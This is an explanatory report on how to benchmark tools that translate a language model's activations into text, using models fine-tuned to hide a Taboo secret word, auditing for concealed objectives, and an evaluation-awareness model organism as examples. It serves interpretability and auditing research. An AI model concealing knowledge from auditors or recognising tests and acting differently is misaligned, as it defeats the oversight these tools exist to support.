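# Baselines for tools that read a language model's activations as text

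## What activation readers do and why a raw score is not enough

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses a stack of layers to compute which token is likely to come next. At each token position, the model maintains a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes as memory shared by all the layers. An activation is the value of that vector at one layer and one position. In the first layer, the activation encodes little more than the token at that position. In the last layer, multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix gives the scores for the next token. The layers in between do the model's computation, and each produces a few thousand unlabelled numbers per token.

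Since about 2020, researchers have built tools that turn a language model's activations into words. This report calls such a tool a reader and the model whose activations it reads the subject model; many papers call them the "verbalizer" and the "target model". Readers are most useful when a model's output leaves something out, for instance when an auditor suspects the model has a concealed objective. But they are hard to evaluate because they can give a correct answer without getting it from the activation.

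The game of Taboo provides a convenient test case. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, fine-tuned on conversations in which the assistant hints at a secret noun but never says it. Each copy has its own noun, which appears nowhere in the training data or the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) prints a sample conversation for the word "gold" in which the assistant mentions Olympic victory, wedding rings and edible flakes on desserts. In other training samples, the user demands the word outright and the assistant declines. Suppose an auditor cannot get the word from the "gold" model by asking and turns to an activation reader.

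### What goes in and what comes out

Token lenses are the simplest readers. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, of Gurnee and colleagues first corrects for what the remaining layers would do on average. It multiplies the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ by a matrix $J_\ell$, the average derivative of the final-layer vector (at the same and later positions) with respect to $h_\ell$ over a thousand text samples, and then applies the output layer $W_U$:

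$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

This kind of lens takes no question. It ranks the whole vocabulary, and the auditor checks whether "gold" is near the top. It can only return single tokens. For example, on a transcript about blackmail, the J-lens returned the fragment "black". This limit doesn't matter here because the Taboo nouns are all one token long.

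An activation oracle takes a question as well. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a language model to answer free-form questions about activations that they insert into its prompt. The prompt holds a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and the question. At each placeholder the method takes the vector $h_i$ already there and adds the subject model's activation $v_i$, rescaled to the same length:

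$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The oracle then writes its answer as ordinary text. For Taboo, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, the auditor can take the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and ask "What is the secret word?" The oracle was trained on about a million examples, all from the original model, so it receives no activations from a Taboo model until the test.

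A natural language autoencoder (NLA) goes back to working without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together: one turns an activation into a few paragraphs of description, and the other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation $h$ from it. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

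$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar h$ the average one. A score of 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and 1 is perfect; their NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. The auditor searches the description for "gold". A high FVE does not make every sentence of the description true, and the authors report explanations that name specific things absent from the text, usually on the right theme.

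Phrase lenses return short lists, like token lenses, but the entries can be longer than a token. The template lens of Gurnee and colleagues uses a fixed list of roughly 12,700 words, each with its own direction in activation space. Their oracle lens instead uses a trained model to propose free-form phrases whose directions, added together, approximate the activation. The Concept Lens from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) needs less training. It takes top tokens from a token lens as the possible first tokens of longer concepts, has the subject model complete them, and scores every candidate against the activation. On the blackmail transcript, the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing". On the "gold" model, an auditor would hope for something like "an Olympic gold medal".

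### Four routes to "gold"

If the reader prints "gold", the auditor hopes this means that the fine-tuned model represents its secret word at that point and that the reader has translated the representation. Such information is privileged because the subject model's input text does not supply it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) sets a somewhat stricter standard, under which information is privileged only if one can get it by inspecting the model's internals but not by prompting the model.

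A reader can also produce the same word through text inversion, which means reconstructing the text around an activation and reasoning from it. This is possible because activations carry much of the surrounding wording. If the auditor took the activation just after the hint about Olympic victory and wedding rings, the reader may have recovered the hint and solved the riddle, as anyone with the transcript could. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) includes a reader trained only to reconstruct the source text, with no signal about which parts would matter for later questions. Its plain version, built on Qwen3-4B, scored 0.411 on a question-answering test, about four fifths of the 0.516 scored by LatentQA, a reader trained directly on questions about activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), which introduces the AObench tests, gives the need to control for text inversion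 as the main reason that activation oracles are hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues controlled for it on Taboo by taking activations from prompts that make no reference to the secret, which leaves no hint to reconstruct.

Most readers are also language models, so they can answer from facts learned in their own training. Li and colleagues give the example of a text about a person called Alice and a question about her country of origin. The reader may recover only the name from the activations, then answer from what it has learned about Alice. To isolate this effect, they invented people with made-up attributes and trained the reader's model, but not the subject model, on those facts. A reader that only translated activations should have scored zero. Patchscopes, which inserts the activation into a model with no special training in reading activations, scored between 0.24 and 0.50 depending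 on the attribute, and a reader fine-tuned on questions about activations scored between 0.12 and 0.45. Luck may account for part of these scores, since the invented data offered at most ten answers per attribute, but information from the subject model cannot account for any part of them.

In practice, a single answer can draw on more than one of these routes. One of the training hints for "gold" is that the element's abbreviation matches Australia's country code, and solving it takes both the text of the hint and some chemistry. Anthropic raises a subtler case, in which a model has picked up various facts about a user but has not combined them to conclude that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics then combines them itself. The activation contains the facts but not the conclusion, so an auditor who reported that the model "believes" the user is Irish would be wrong.

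A reader can also score well by guessing. If it prints the same word most of the time, it will score highly on a model whose secret is that word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests readers on a set of models with different secret words. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the outputs for models with other secrets. The paper attributes the unusually high hit rates for "book" and "song" to this habit.

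Scoring rules can further raise the score a reader gets by guessing. In the study of the "book" outputs, a mention in any one of four samples counts. Li and colleagues ran Patchscopes so that it produced one output for each layer of the reader's model, and they counted it correct if any output contained the answer. When they shuffled the attributes of their invented people, so that names no longer hinted at them, Patchscopes still scored 0.24 on favourite sport and 0.27 on favourite board game, while nearly everything else fell to 0.10 or below. They suspect lucky hits, because the number of sports and board games is limited. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that most activation oracle replies follow one template, "The secret word in the text is", followed by a word, so there is nearly always a guess to mark. The paper's exact-match rule also accepts any reply containing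 the target as a substring, so "leafy" counts as a hit for "leaf".

All of this makes a bare percentage hard to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues report 21% accuracy for their oracle on Taboo. A blind guesser who knew the twenty secret words would be right 5% of the time, and one who knew only a pool of a thousand common nouns would be right 0.1% of the time, so 21% is about four times chance in the first case and about two hundred times in the second. The test format also affects the reader's score. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) reports that, for all four oracles tested on the secret-word task, scoring a list of candidate words gave higher accuracy than letting the oracle write freely. If the reader is given a list, a fair comparison requires giving the guesser the same list.

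### Floors, rivals and ceilings

A floor is the score of a method that cannot have read the relevant internal state. The method may be a constant guess, the reader itself given an activation from a different test item (a donor activation), or a language model given the subject model's input text and the question but no activation (a text-only baseline). A rival method uses the subject model's outputs or activations and is meant to get the same answer with fewer resources. A ceiling is an estimate of the best score any reader could reach on the task, under stated assumptions.

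| Comparison | Kind | Route it rules out if the reader clearly wins | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess or donor activation | Floor | Guessing, including guesses from the question's wording | Text inversion; the reader's knowledge applied to rebuilt text |
| Text-only baseline | Floor | Text inversion; the reader's knowledge applied to the text | Gaps in skill between the baseline model and the reader |
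| Asking the subject model | Rival | None directly | Where the reader's extra answers come from |
| Linear probe or token lens | Rival | None directly | Where the reader's extra answers come from |
| Score with the answer supplied | Ceiling | None | All four routes |

The donor control rules out less than it appears to. Replacing the "gold" model's activation with one from the "moon" model exposes a reader that always guesses "gold". A reader that works by text inversion still passes, because the swap also changes the text it reconstructs. A reader that relies on its own knowledge can pass in the same way. When the activation comes from a text about Bob instead of Alice, the reader answers about Bob, without needing anything the subject model has worked out. Only the text-only baseline catches this, and only if the model it uses is about as capable as the reader. Li and colleagues used the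 same type of model for both.

For the "gold" model, the text-only baseline depends on where the activation came from. It will be high after a run of hints, because they make the answer easy to work out. On a prompt without hints, the baseline model has only the question to go on, so it does no better than guessing. Beating the baseline in either case shows only that the reader does better on average, so some of its correct answers can still be guesses.

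Comparing the reader with rival methods helps with a more practical question, whether the reader is worth using. An auditor who can get "gold" by prompting the subject model cleverly does not need an oracle, even a faithful one. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled activations) or a token lens takes the same activation as the oracle but uses a fraction of the compute. The lens is also informative because it has no separate language model that could supply facts of its own.

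Ceilings help avoid the opposite mistake of blaming the reader for missing information that was never in the activation. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles for open models averaged about 14% on a version of the invented-people task. They describe the best achievable score there as unclear, so it isn't possible to tell whether the oracles read the activations poorly or recovered most of the information available.

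### Three things called "oracle"

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it makes frequent mistakes and often answers even when its confidence is low. The oracle lens lists phrases, and its training rewards it for approximating the activation but supplies no correct answers. Despite their names, neither reader is an oracle in the benchmarking sense, a method that is given all or part of the correct answer, and either can score below a method that needs less compute.

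Gong and colleagues use "oracle" in two of these senses in one paper. They compare Concept Lens with a competing tool called the oracle lens, and they also run Concept Lens in an "oracle-candidate" setting. Concept Lens normally has to generate the right concept and then rank it. In the oracle-candidate setting, the experimenters add the right concept to the list, so the test measures only the ranking. For the J-lens version on Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of test items with the right concept in the top ten from 44.3% to 91.9%.

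The second figure, 91.9%, is an upper bound on what this ranking procedure could score on these items with better candidate proposals, provided the other candidates stay the same. Adding the right concept changes nothing if the method had already proposed it, and can only help if it had not. A reader that ranks candidates differently could beat this bound. Replacing the J-lens with a variant, the R-lens, gives 95.9% in the same setting on the same model.

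## Predictors that never see the right activation

An auditor can set a baseline by withholding the right activation from the reader and measuring how much of the score remains. The crudest baselines replace the reader with a random pick. More careful ones keep the reader, its prompt and its question, and change only the input vector. A baseline that keeps more of the real test can account for more of the reader's score without the right activation.

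### Chance and the most common answer

The uniform-chance baseline guesses at random, using only the answer format. If the auditor offers a list of $m$ answers, a random pick is right with probability $1/m$, or 5% for twenty secret words. If a mention in any of four samples counts as a hit, the probability rises to $1-0.95^4$, or 18.5%, for four independent picks.

Some benchmarks adjust scores for chance before reporting them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports chance-adjusted AObench scores of 0.244 for the original activation oracle recipe and 0.435 for the improved one. A common way to adjust a raw score $s$ for a chance level $c$ is $(s-c)/(1-c)$, which puts random guessing at 0 and a perfect reader at 1. This corrects only for uniform guessing, so a reader that always gives the same well-chosen answer still scores above 0.

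Ranked answers, such as those of a token lens, need a different calculation. The usual criterion is whether the target lands in the top ten. In a random order over $V$ entries this has probability $10/V$. Researchers often check many layers and count a hit at any of them, which multiplies the chances. Gong and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B at layers 4 to 29, which makes 26 layers, and the model has about 128,000 tokens:

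$$P(\text{top-10 hit at any layer}) \approx \frac{26\times 10}{128{,}000} = 0.20\%$$

The paper gives the same 0.20% for a random ordering when the target is among the candidates. For Llama-3.3-70B, with 42 layers and the same vocabulary, the sum is 0.33%, which also matches the paper. The sum is an upper bound whether or not the layers are independent, because a target that makes the top ten at two layers is added twice but is only one success. Neighbouring layers of a real lens tend to produce similar lists, so a given number of layers gives fewer independent attempts than the formula assumes.

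When the method has to propose the target, the random figure for Llama-3.1-8B drops to 0.03%, because a concept missing from the list can't be ranked. The ratio of the two figures implies that, for an average item, the target was on the list at about four of the 26 layers.

A predictor can easily beat 0.20% without reading any activation, though. Many of the 128,000 tokens are word fragments, punctuation or pieces of other languages, which nobody would propose as the concept behind a sentence. Suppose the target is always one of 5,000 common nouns, and a predictor puts those nouns at the top of its list in random order. It would score a hit 0.2% of the time at a single layer and about 5% of the time over 26 independent shuffles, which is twenty-five times the rate in the random row.

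The majority baseline goes further by using the test's label frequencies, and always gives the most common label. This catches a reader that scores well by relying on those frequencies. On a yes/no test where 80% of the answers are "no", a constant "no" scores 80%, so a reader that scores 82% does only slightly better with access to the activations. On a balanced test, the majority baseline scores the same as uniform chance. The equivalent for a lens is to submit one fixed list for every item, such as the lens's own average ranking over all items.

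A constant answer can also hide a reader's ability. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles*, oracles built on Qwen models often default to "No" whatever the question. The original oracle scored 0.50 accuracy, which is chance, when judging from a model's reasoning whether it was deferring to the user. But when items were ranked by the gap between the oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No", a random positive item came out above a random negative one 83% of the time (an AUC of 0.83, where a constant or random predictor gets 0.5). So chance accuracy doesn't prove that the reader got nothing from the activation, because the threshold between "Yes" and "No" may be in the wrong place.

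### The question without the activation

A question-only baseline gives the reader, or its underlying model, only the question, without the activation. Unlike the majority baseline, which gives one answer for the whole test, it can answer each question differently. It identifies questions whose answers can be guessed from their wording and the reader's general knowledge. If an auditor asks "Is the model hiding information about organ harvesting?", the sensible guess is yes, so a yes from the reader gives the auditor very little information.

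The order of the options in a question can bias an activation reader's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained for research on whether models can recognise a test without saying so. The paper asked an activation oracle whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then asked again with the options reversed, to offset a bias toward the option mentioned last. It compared the scores for the two words and averaged over the two orders. If the activation contributes $a$ to the difference between the scores and the order contributes $b$, one order gives $a+b$ and the other $a-b$, so the average is $a$. The order bias cancels only if it is the same size in both orders. Any general preference for one of the words remains in $a$, and removing it requires a run without the activation.

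The no-activation control gives the oracle its usual prompt, including the layer number and placeholder tokens, but does not add the subject model's vector. It therefore also catches answers triggered by the prompt format alone. For example, an oracle trained on many examples about hidden instructions may produce answers about hidden instructions whenever its prompt contains placeholders.

For the secret-word test, one can work out a limit on this control without running it. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp use twenty words, 100 prompts for the subject model and three wordings of the oracle's question, which makes 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. The oracle never gets the subject model's text, so with the activations gone its input is the same for all twenty words. Let $q(w)$ be the probability that it then answers with word $w$. Each word is the right answer in a twentieth of the samples,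 so

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{w} q(w) \le \frac{1}{20}.$$

No method can beat 5% without activations, even if it knows the list of twenty words. The four oracles in the study scored between 17% and 65%, depending on the oracle and the method, so guessing can't account for most of their correct answers. The no-activation score for free text is probably well below 5%, since almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the twenty words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password" or "yes" instead, or nothing.

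The bound applies to the average over words. It is useless for a single word, because an oracle that always answers "moon" is right every time on the "moon" model. In the paper's results, accuracy differed by a factor of about ten between words, so a claim that an oracle can read "moon" needs a baseline for that word.

When the questions concern the real world, there is no such bound, so the control has to be run. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* includes a case study of Qwen3 models on political topics that Chinese models refuse to discuss or misreport, and concludes that the oracle's own pretraining knowledge dominates its answers. The researchers used prompts about the persecution of Falun Gong, the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square and the detention camps in Xinjiang, and ran the oracle with and without the subject model's activations. Without them,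 the oracle revealed the censored information more readily and sometimes did better on the Falun Gong and Tiananmen prompts.

The likely reason is that the oracle is itself a fine-tuned Qwen3. It learned the same facts in pretraining as the subject model, and training it on a broad mix of questions, some about concealed information, seems to have made it less likely to refuse. An auditor who saw only the run with activations would have concluded that the oracle had extracted suppressed knowledge from the subject model. The case study has just three prompts, but a few cases are enough to refute a claim of that kind. The oracle also distinguished sensitive topics from banal ones every time, which the researchers considered a low bar. The paper recommends a no-activation run as a standard check for future evaluations.

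Sometimes an oracle's default answers are obvious without a control. In another experiment in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the oracle had to predict the result of an arithmetic problem from activations taken before the subject model had written any of the answer. It kept giving the same few numbers, including "10" and "12", whether the correct result was 138 or −8,369. As with the oracles that default to "No", the correct number might still have ranked high among the answers it did not write. The researchers did not test for this rigorously.

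### Noise of the same size

Leaving out the activation removes information from the oracle's input, but it also makes the input vector shorter than those the oracle usually received in training. Karvonen and colleagues rescale each activation to the length of the placeholder vector and add the two. If the two are at right angles, their sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the placeholder alone, or about 41% longer. The unfamiliar length alone may make the oracle behave oddly and guess worse than it could, which would make the baseline too low.

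Adding a random vector of the same length fixes this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to perpendicular to any given vector, so the sum is nearly $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as either vector. This noise control keeps the size of the disturbance but removes its content. It detects a reader that writes more, or is more likely to report something strange, whenever any vector is added at its placeholders.

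Random noise doesn't look much like an activation. A model's activations share a large common component, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests that vectors without it are probably unfamiliar to a reader trained on raw activations. The paper makes this point about differences between two models' activations, but it also applies to noise. A stricter baseline would start from the average activation and add random variation with the same spread as the real data. The reader would then get a vector that resembles a real activation but doesn't come from any particular text.

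Gong and colleagues used random directions in two tests but did not pass them to an oracle in either. In the first, they split single-token words such as "airport" into pieces, built a vector for the whole word from the pieces, and looked for the closest match among 500 reference vectors. The closest match was the right word at least 98.0% of the time in all five models, compared with 0.0% to 0.4% for random vectors, which is close to the 0.2% expected by chance. In the second, they edited the subject model's activations to replace one concept with another and checked whether the answer that fits the new concept entered the model's top ten. It did in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials with their edits, and in 1.7% to 4.8% with random directions of matched size. Without the control, that 1.7% to 4.8% would have counted as part of the concept's effect.

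### A real activation from the wrong item

A donor activation removes the problem of unfamiliar input, because it is a real activation of normal size with the usual common component. The only unusual thing about the run is that the activation doesn't match the correct answer.

Replacing an item's activation with one from another text is a stricter control when the two texts are similar. If the question is about astronomy and the replacement comes from a cookery text, almost any trace of the topic is enough to tell them apart. Gong and colleagues used pairs of sentences with the same form and the same relation but different unstated concepts. They exchanged the activations within each pair and kept the candidate concepts fixed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the right concept was in the top ten for 71.1% of items with the item's own activation and for 0.7% with its partner's. Of the five models, Qwen3-14B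 retained the most after the exchange, falling from 64.9% to 10.1%.

These figures describe favourable cases. The experimenters kept only the pairs where the method had already proposed both concepts unaided (204 of 1,200 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 98 for Qwen3.6-27B), and they read each model at a single layer where preliminary tests had shown a clear signal. The control provides evidence for the size of the drop in those cases, but little evidence of how often the method works in general.

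They also checked whether each activation in a pair favoured its own concept over its partner's. For Llama-3.1-8B, it did 98.3% of the time with the right activation and 1.7% with the wrong one. The second figure adds no information, because swapping the two activations turns every right answer into a wrong one, so the two figures must sum to 100%. The share of pairs in which both comparisons are right is more useful. A method that always prefers the same concept gets one of the two comparisons right in every pair, so it scores 50% on single comparisons but 0% on complete pairs. With the right activations, the five models got both comparisons right in between 85.5% and 98.5% of pairs.

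A donor can also share part of its content with the right activation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether a reader can describe sums of activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give "queen". A reader might say "queen" only because "woman" suggests it. To control for this, the paper also reports results for only those analogies where the reader's description of the third word's activation alone never mentions the target. At the position of the word itself, the full sum produced the target in 77% to 82% of descriptions for these analogies, compared with 80% to 87% for all analogies. The restriction had a much larger effect one position later, where the rate for Gemma-3-12B fell from 73.5% to 39.8%, which suggests that some of its apparent successes came from the third word.

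The strictest donors have the same tokens as the right activation and differ only in what came before. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* gave a model problems that were either complete or missing a key quantity, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool, and collected 54 neutral fragments, like "That means we only need to", that appeared in its reasoning in both cases. An oracle sensitive to the model's state should have answered differently for the two versions of a fragment, but the tested oracle gave both versions the same classification for 53 of the 54. Unlike with an ordinary donor, an oracle can't distinguish the two versions by reconstructing the fragment and reasoning from it, because the fragment is the same in both.

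### The donor test as a matrix

When every item has the same question, as in the secret-word game, the donor test needs no extra runs of the reader. The auditor takes the answer for item $i$ and grades it against the label of every item $j$, which gives a table of scores $s_{ij}$. The diagonal holds the ordinary scores and the other cells hold the donor scores. For $n$ items the two averages are

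$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{ii}, \qquad O=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}s_{ij}.$$

The difference $D-O$ is the part of the score that depends on having the right activation. If the question changes from item to item, the auditor has to rerun the reader with activation $i$ and question $j$, but the arithmetic stays the same.

Suppose four models have the secret words "gold", "moon", "book" and "ship", and the auditor collects many answers from each model. The following made-up table gives the percentage of answers that name each word.

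| Activation from | "gold" | "moon" | "book" | "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gold" model | **50** | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| "moon" model | 0 | **30** | 40 | 10 |
| "book" model | 0 | 0 | **60** | 0 |
| "ship" model | 0 | 10 | 40 | **20** |

The diagonal average $D$ is 40%. The other twelve cells add up to 140, so $O$ is 11.7% and the difference is 28.3 points. "Book" has the highest raw score, 60%, but the reader also outputs "book" 40% of the time for each of the other models, which leaves a margin of 20 points. "Gold" has a margin of 50 and "moon" one of 26.7, so "book" ranks third by margin. A reader that always output "book" would get 25% both on and off the diagonal, for a difference of zero.

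*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a matrix of this kind, which revealed the overuse of "book" described in the previous section. A second matrix shows the effect of extra training on the paper's reader for Qwen2.5-7B, which was rewarded for naming the secret words of six models and then tested on seven others. The average on the diagonal rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of the wrong word mostly stayed below 2%, so the reader had learned more than to say concrete nouns. The exception was "snow", which the reader now named in up to 12.6% of the descriptions for models with other secrets, so its score on the "snow" model should be discounted accordingly.

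Such a table is imprecise if its samples come from only a handful of models, even if there are thousands of samples. With seven validation models and two training runs, a change in one model's result in one run moved the average hit rate at some positions by about 7 percentage points. At each token position before the user's message, a given model produces the same activation for every prompt, so using twenty prompts means reading one activation repeatedly. An auditor should resample whole models when estimating the uncertainty of $D-O$. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp similarly resampled secret words when they compared their methods.

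Off-diagonal accuracy is also harder to interpret when different items can share an answer. On a balanced yes/no test, about half of the randomly chosen donors have the same label as the item, so a perfect reader gets 100% on the diagonal and about 50% off it. If the auditor uses only donors with the opposite label, the perfect reader gets 100% on the diagonal and 0% off it, while a reader that always outputs "no" gets 50% on both.

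A large difference still doesn't mean that the answer came from facts the subject model had learned. Li and colleagues showed this by changing the answer key and keeping the activations the same. They trained a subject model on the shuffled version of their data about invented people, then graded the reader's answers against the original attributes, which that model had never learned. The fine-tuned reader scored 0.94 on country of origin. When the subject model was trained on the original data and the answers were graded against the shuffled attributes, the reader scored 0.03. The reader apparently recovered the name and predicted the country from it. A reader that does this passes an ordinary donor test on the original data.

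### Vague answers

A reader can beat most of the floors so far by saying something true of every item. Suppose it answers "The model is thinking of a short, everyday noun" for each of the four models in the table. A strict match scores this as zero, but a lenient grader who accepts any statement consistent with the label gives it 100% on the diagonal, compared with 40% for the more specific reader. Comparing it with uniform chance doesn't expose the problem, because a random pick from the list of words would score only 25%. $D-O$ does, because the statement is just as consistent with the other three words, so it also gets 100% off the diagonal and the difference is zero. This check requires the auditor to send the matched and mismatched pairs to the same grader with the same instructions.

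In practice, readers do sometimes give generic descriptions that could fit many inputs. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp cite an earlier finding that about half of an oracle's free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, training with a smaller reward for the right word pushed the reader toward such descriptions. After one pass through the data, words such as "hint", "secret" and "reveal" appeared in nearly 100% of its descriptions at almost all positions, and it showed little lasting improvement at naming the secret word. The paper concludes that the reader was describing the concealment game regardless of the input.

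They also tried subtracting points whenever the reader named another training model's secret word. Recovery of the right word rose quickly to about 45% at some positions and then declined, and late in training the reader talked more about hints and secrets. One explanation they offer is that the penalty made describing the game safer than risking a wrong word. Penalising specific errors without rewarding specific successes enough tends to push any reader, including a human forecaster, towards safe generalities.

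Whether such an answer is uninformative depends on what the auditor wants to know. "The model is concealing a word" doesn't help distinguish one Taboo model from another, but it would be a discovery about a model that nobody had suspected of concealing anything. To test that claim, the donors should come from ordinary models that don't play Taboo. An answer that appears for the Taboo models but not for the ordinary ones carries information, even though it scores $D-O=0$ among the Taboo models.

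AObench grades vagueness separately, by whether the oracle's description of the subject model's reasoning is concrete and specific to the problem. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, the improved training recipe raised the chance-adjusted score on this measure from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. The measure needs to be paired with one for hallucination, since an oracle can become more specific by inventing details. The paper attributes an early shift in its hallucination results to the new training data, which taught the oracle to make more specific claims, so that more of its errors were counted.

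Repeated sampling is a weaker safeguard here than its results suggest. The same paper suggests asking an oracle ten times and keeping only the answers on which at least 80% of the samples agree. On the secret-word task, this kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of the kept answers were right, compared with 46.6% without the filter. The filter works there because grading is strict and a default answer is almost always wrong. But a reader that always answers "the model is uncertain about the next step" would pass the filter every time, so the filter doesn't help when a lenient grader would accept that answer.

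### Subject models with random weights

The baselines so far use either a trained subject model or none. Another control keeps the subject model's architecture and input text but replaces its trained weights with random ones. Any score the tool still achieves must come from the tool itself or from information about the text that remains in the untrained network's activations.

The idea goes back to work on image classifiers. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps. Those maps looked convincing, but they traced the edges in the image and had little to do with what the classifier had learned.

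In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to language models, using sparse autoencoders. These learn to rebuild each activation from a small number of directions, in the hope that each direction stands for a recognisable concept. They are usually judged by how well they rebuild the activation and how well an automatic pipeline can explain in words when each direction is active. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions of those models with weights randomised in several ways. In many settings, the autoencoders for the original and randomised models scored similarly on both measures.

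This is worrying for tools that read activations as text, because the natural language autoencoder also uses reconstruction as its measure of success. An untrained network still passes along information about its input tokens, and directions that respond to particular tokens are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues conclude that the common measures are useful but insufficient. They recommend routinely using randomised baselines and measuring how abstract the recovered features are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has since examined whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines at all.

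The control is harder to apply to a reader like an activation oracle. Heap and colleagues trained a new sparse autoencoder on each random network. An oracle trained on normal activations will probably fail on vectors from a random network simply because it has never seen anything like them, and the low score will make its normal performance look better than it is. A fair control requires training a second oracle on the random network from the start. That doubles the training compute and breaks the usual arrangement, in which the oracle starts as a copy of the subject model and so already uses the same internal directions.

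For secret-word models, a similar control takes less work. The auditor can run the same prompts through the original model, before the fine-tuning that installed the secret word, and give those activations to the oracle. They are the kind of activations the oracle was trained on, and they reflect the prompt and ordinary language training but not the fine-tuning. If the oracle still answers "gold" as often as it did with the fine-tuned model's activations, the fine-tuned model had no part in the answer.

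## A language model given the text instead of the activation

The text-only baseline tests directly for text inversion, which most of the controls described so far do not detect. If a language model given only the input text and the question answers as well as the reader, the test provides no evidence that the reader found anything beyond the text.

### Running the comparison

Li and colleagues use test items such as the text "Balearic islands. Paella is a characteristic", paired with a question about the dish's country of origin and the accepted answer "Spain". To score a reader, the auditor runs the subject model on the text, extracts activations and passes them to the reader with the question. To score the baseline, the auditor puts the text and the question into the prompt of an ordinary language model of the same type as the reader. Both models need general knowledge to answer, since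 the word "Spain" isn't in the text. The auditor then grades both sets of answers by the same rule and compares them item by item. Li and colleagues use McNemar's test, which is based only on the items that exactly one method answered correctly.

Small mismatches between the two runs can make the baseline too weak. If the baseline model gets only the tokens whose activations the reader receives, it lacks the earlier text that those activations also reflect. A strict length limit penalises a chat model that starts with a preamble. The wording of the question also has to match. LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning), a reader in the study that was fine-tuned on LatentQA's questions about activations, lost 4.4 points of accuracy on average when equivalent questions were worded differently. When a question falsely hinted that the currency in a text about a New Zealand coin was the shekel, LIT gave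 that answer.

### Public facts

Li and colleagues began with six categories of public facts that earlier papers had used to evaluate readers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, with each model reading its own activations. LIT received the activations of every token in the text, and Patchscopes received one activation. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. The table gives the accuracies for Llama.

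| Category | Items | Patchscopes | LIT | Text-only | Rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 128 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food's country | 36 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 864 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 176 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
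| Average | | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On average, the text-only model did as well as LIT and much better than Patchscopes. For Ministral, it averaged 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes. The paper concludes that these categories don't require privileged information, so a high score on them can't show that a reader has any.

Despite the averages, LIT was significantly better than the text-only Llama on athletes' positions and sports, the two largest categories. If every item counts equally, instead of every category, LIT leads by 71% to 66%. For Ministral, the text-only model still leads by this measure, 69% to 66%.

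The last column of the table shows how LIT could have reached its scores by text inversion. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama to reconstruct text from activations, using 8.8 million passages from a search dataset. Given the activations of every token, it reproduced the test texts almost word for word, with a BLEU score (a measure of overlapping word sequences) of 95 out of 100. They then gave the rebuilt texts to an ordinary Llama, which scored almost exactly the same as it had with the originals. This proves that inversion would be enough for most of LIT's score, though not that LIT works this way.

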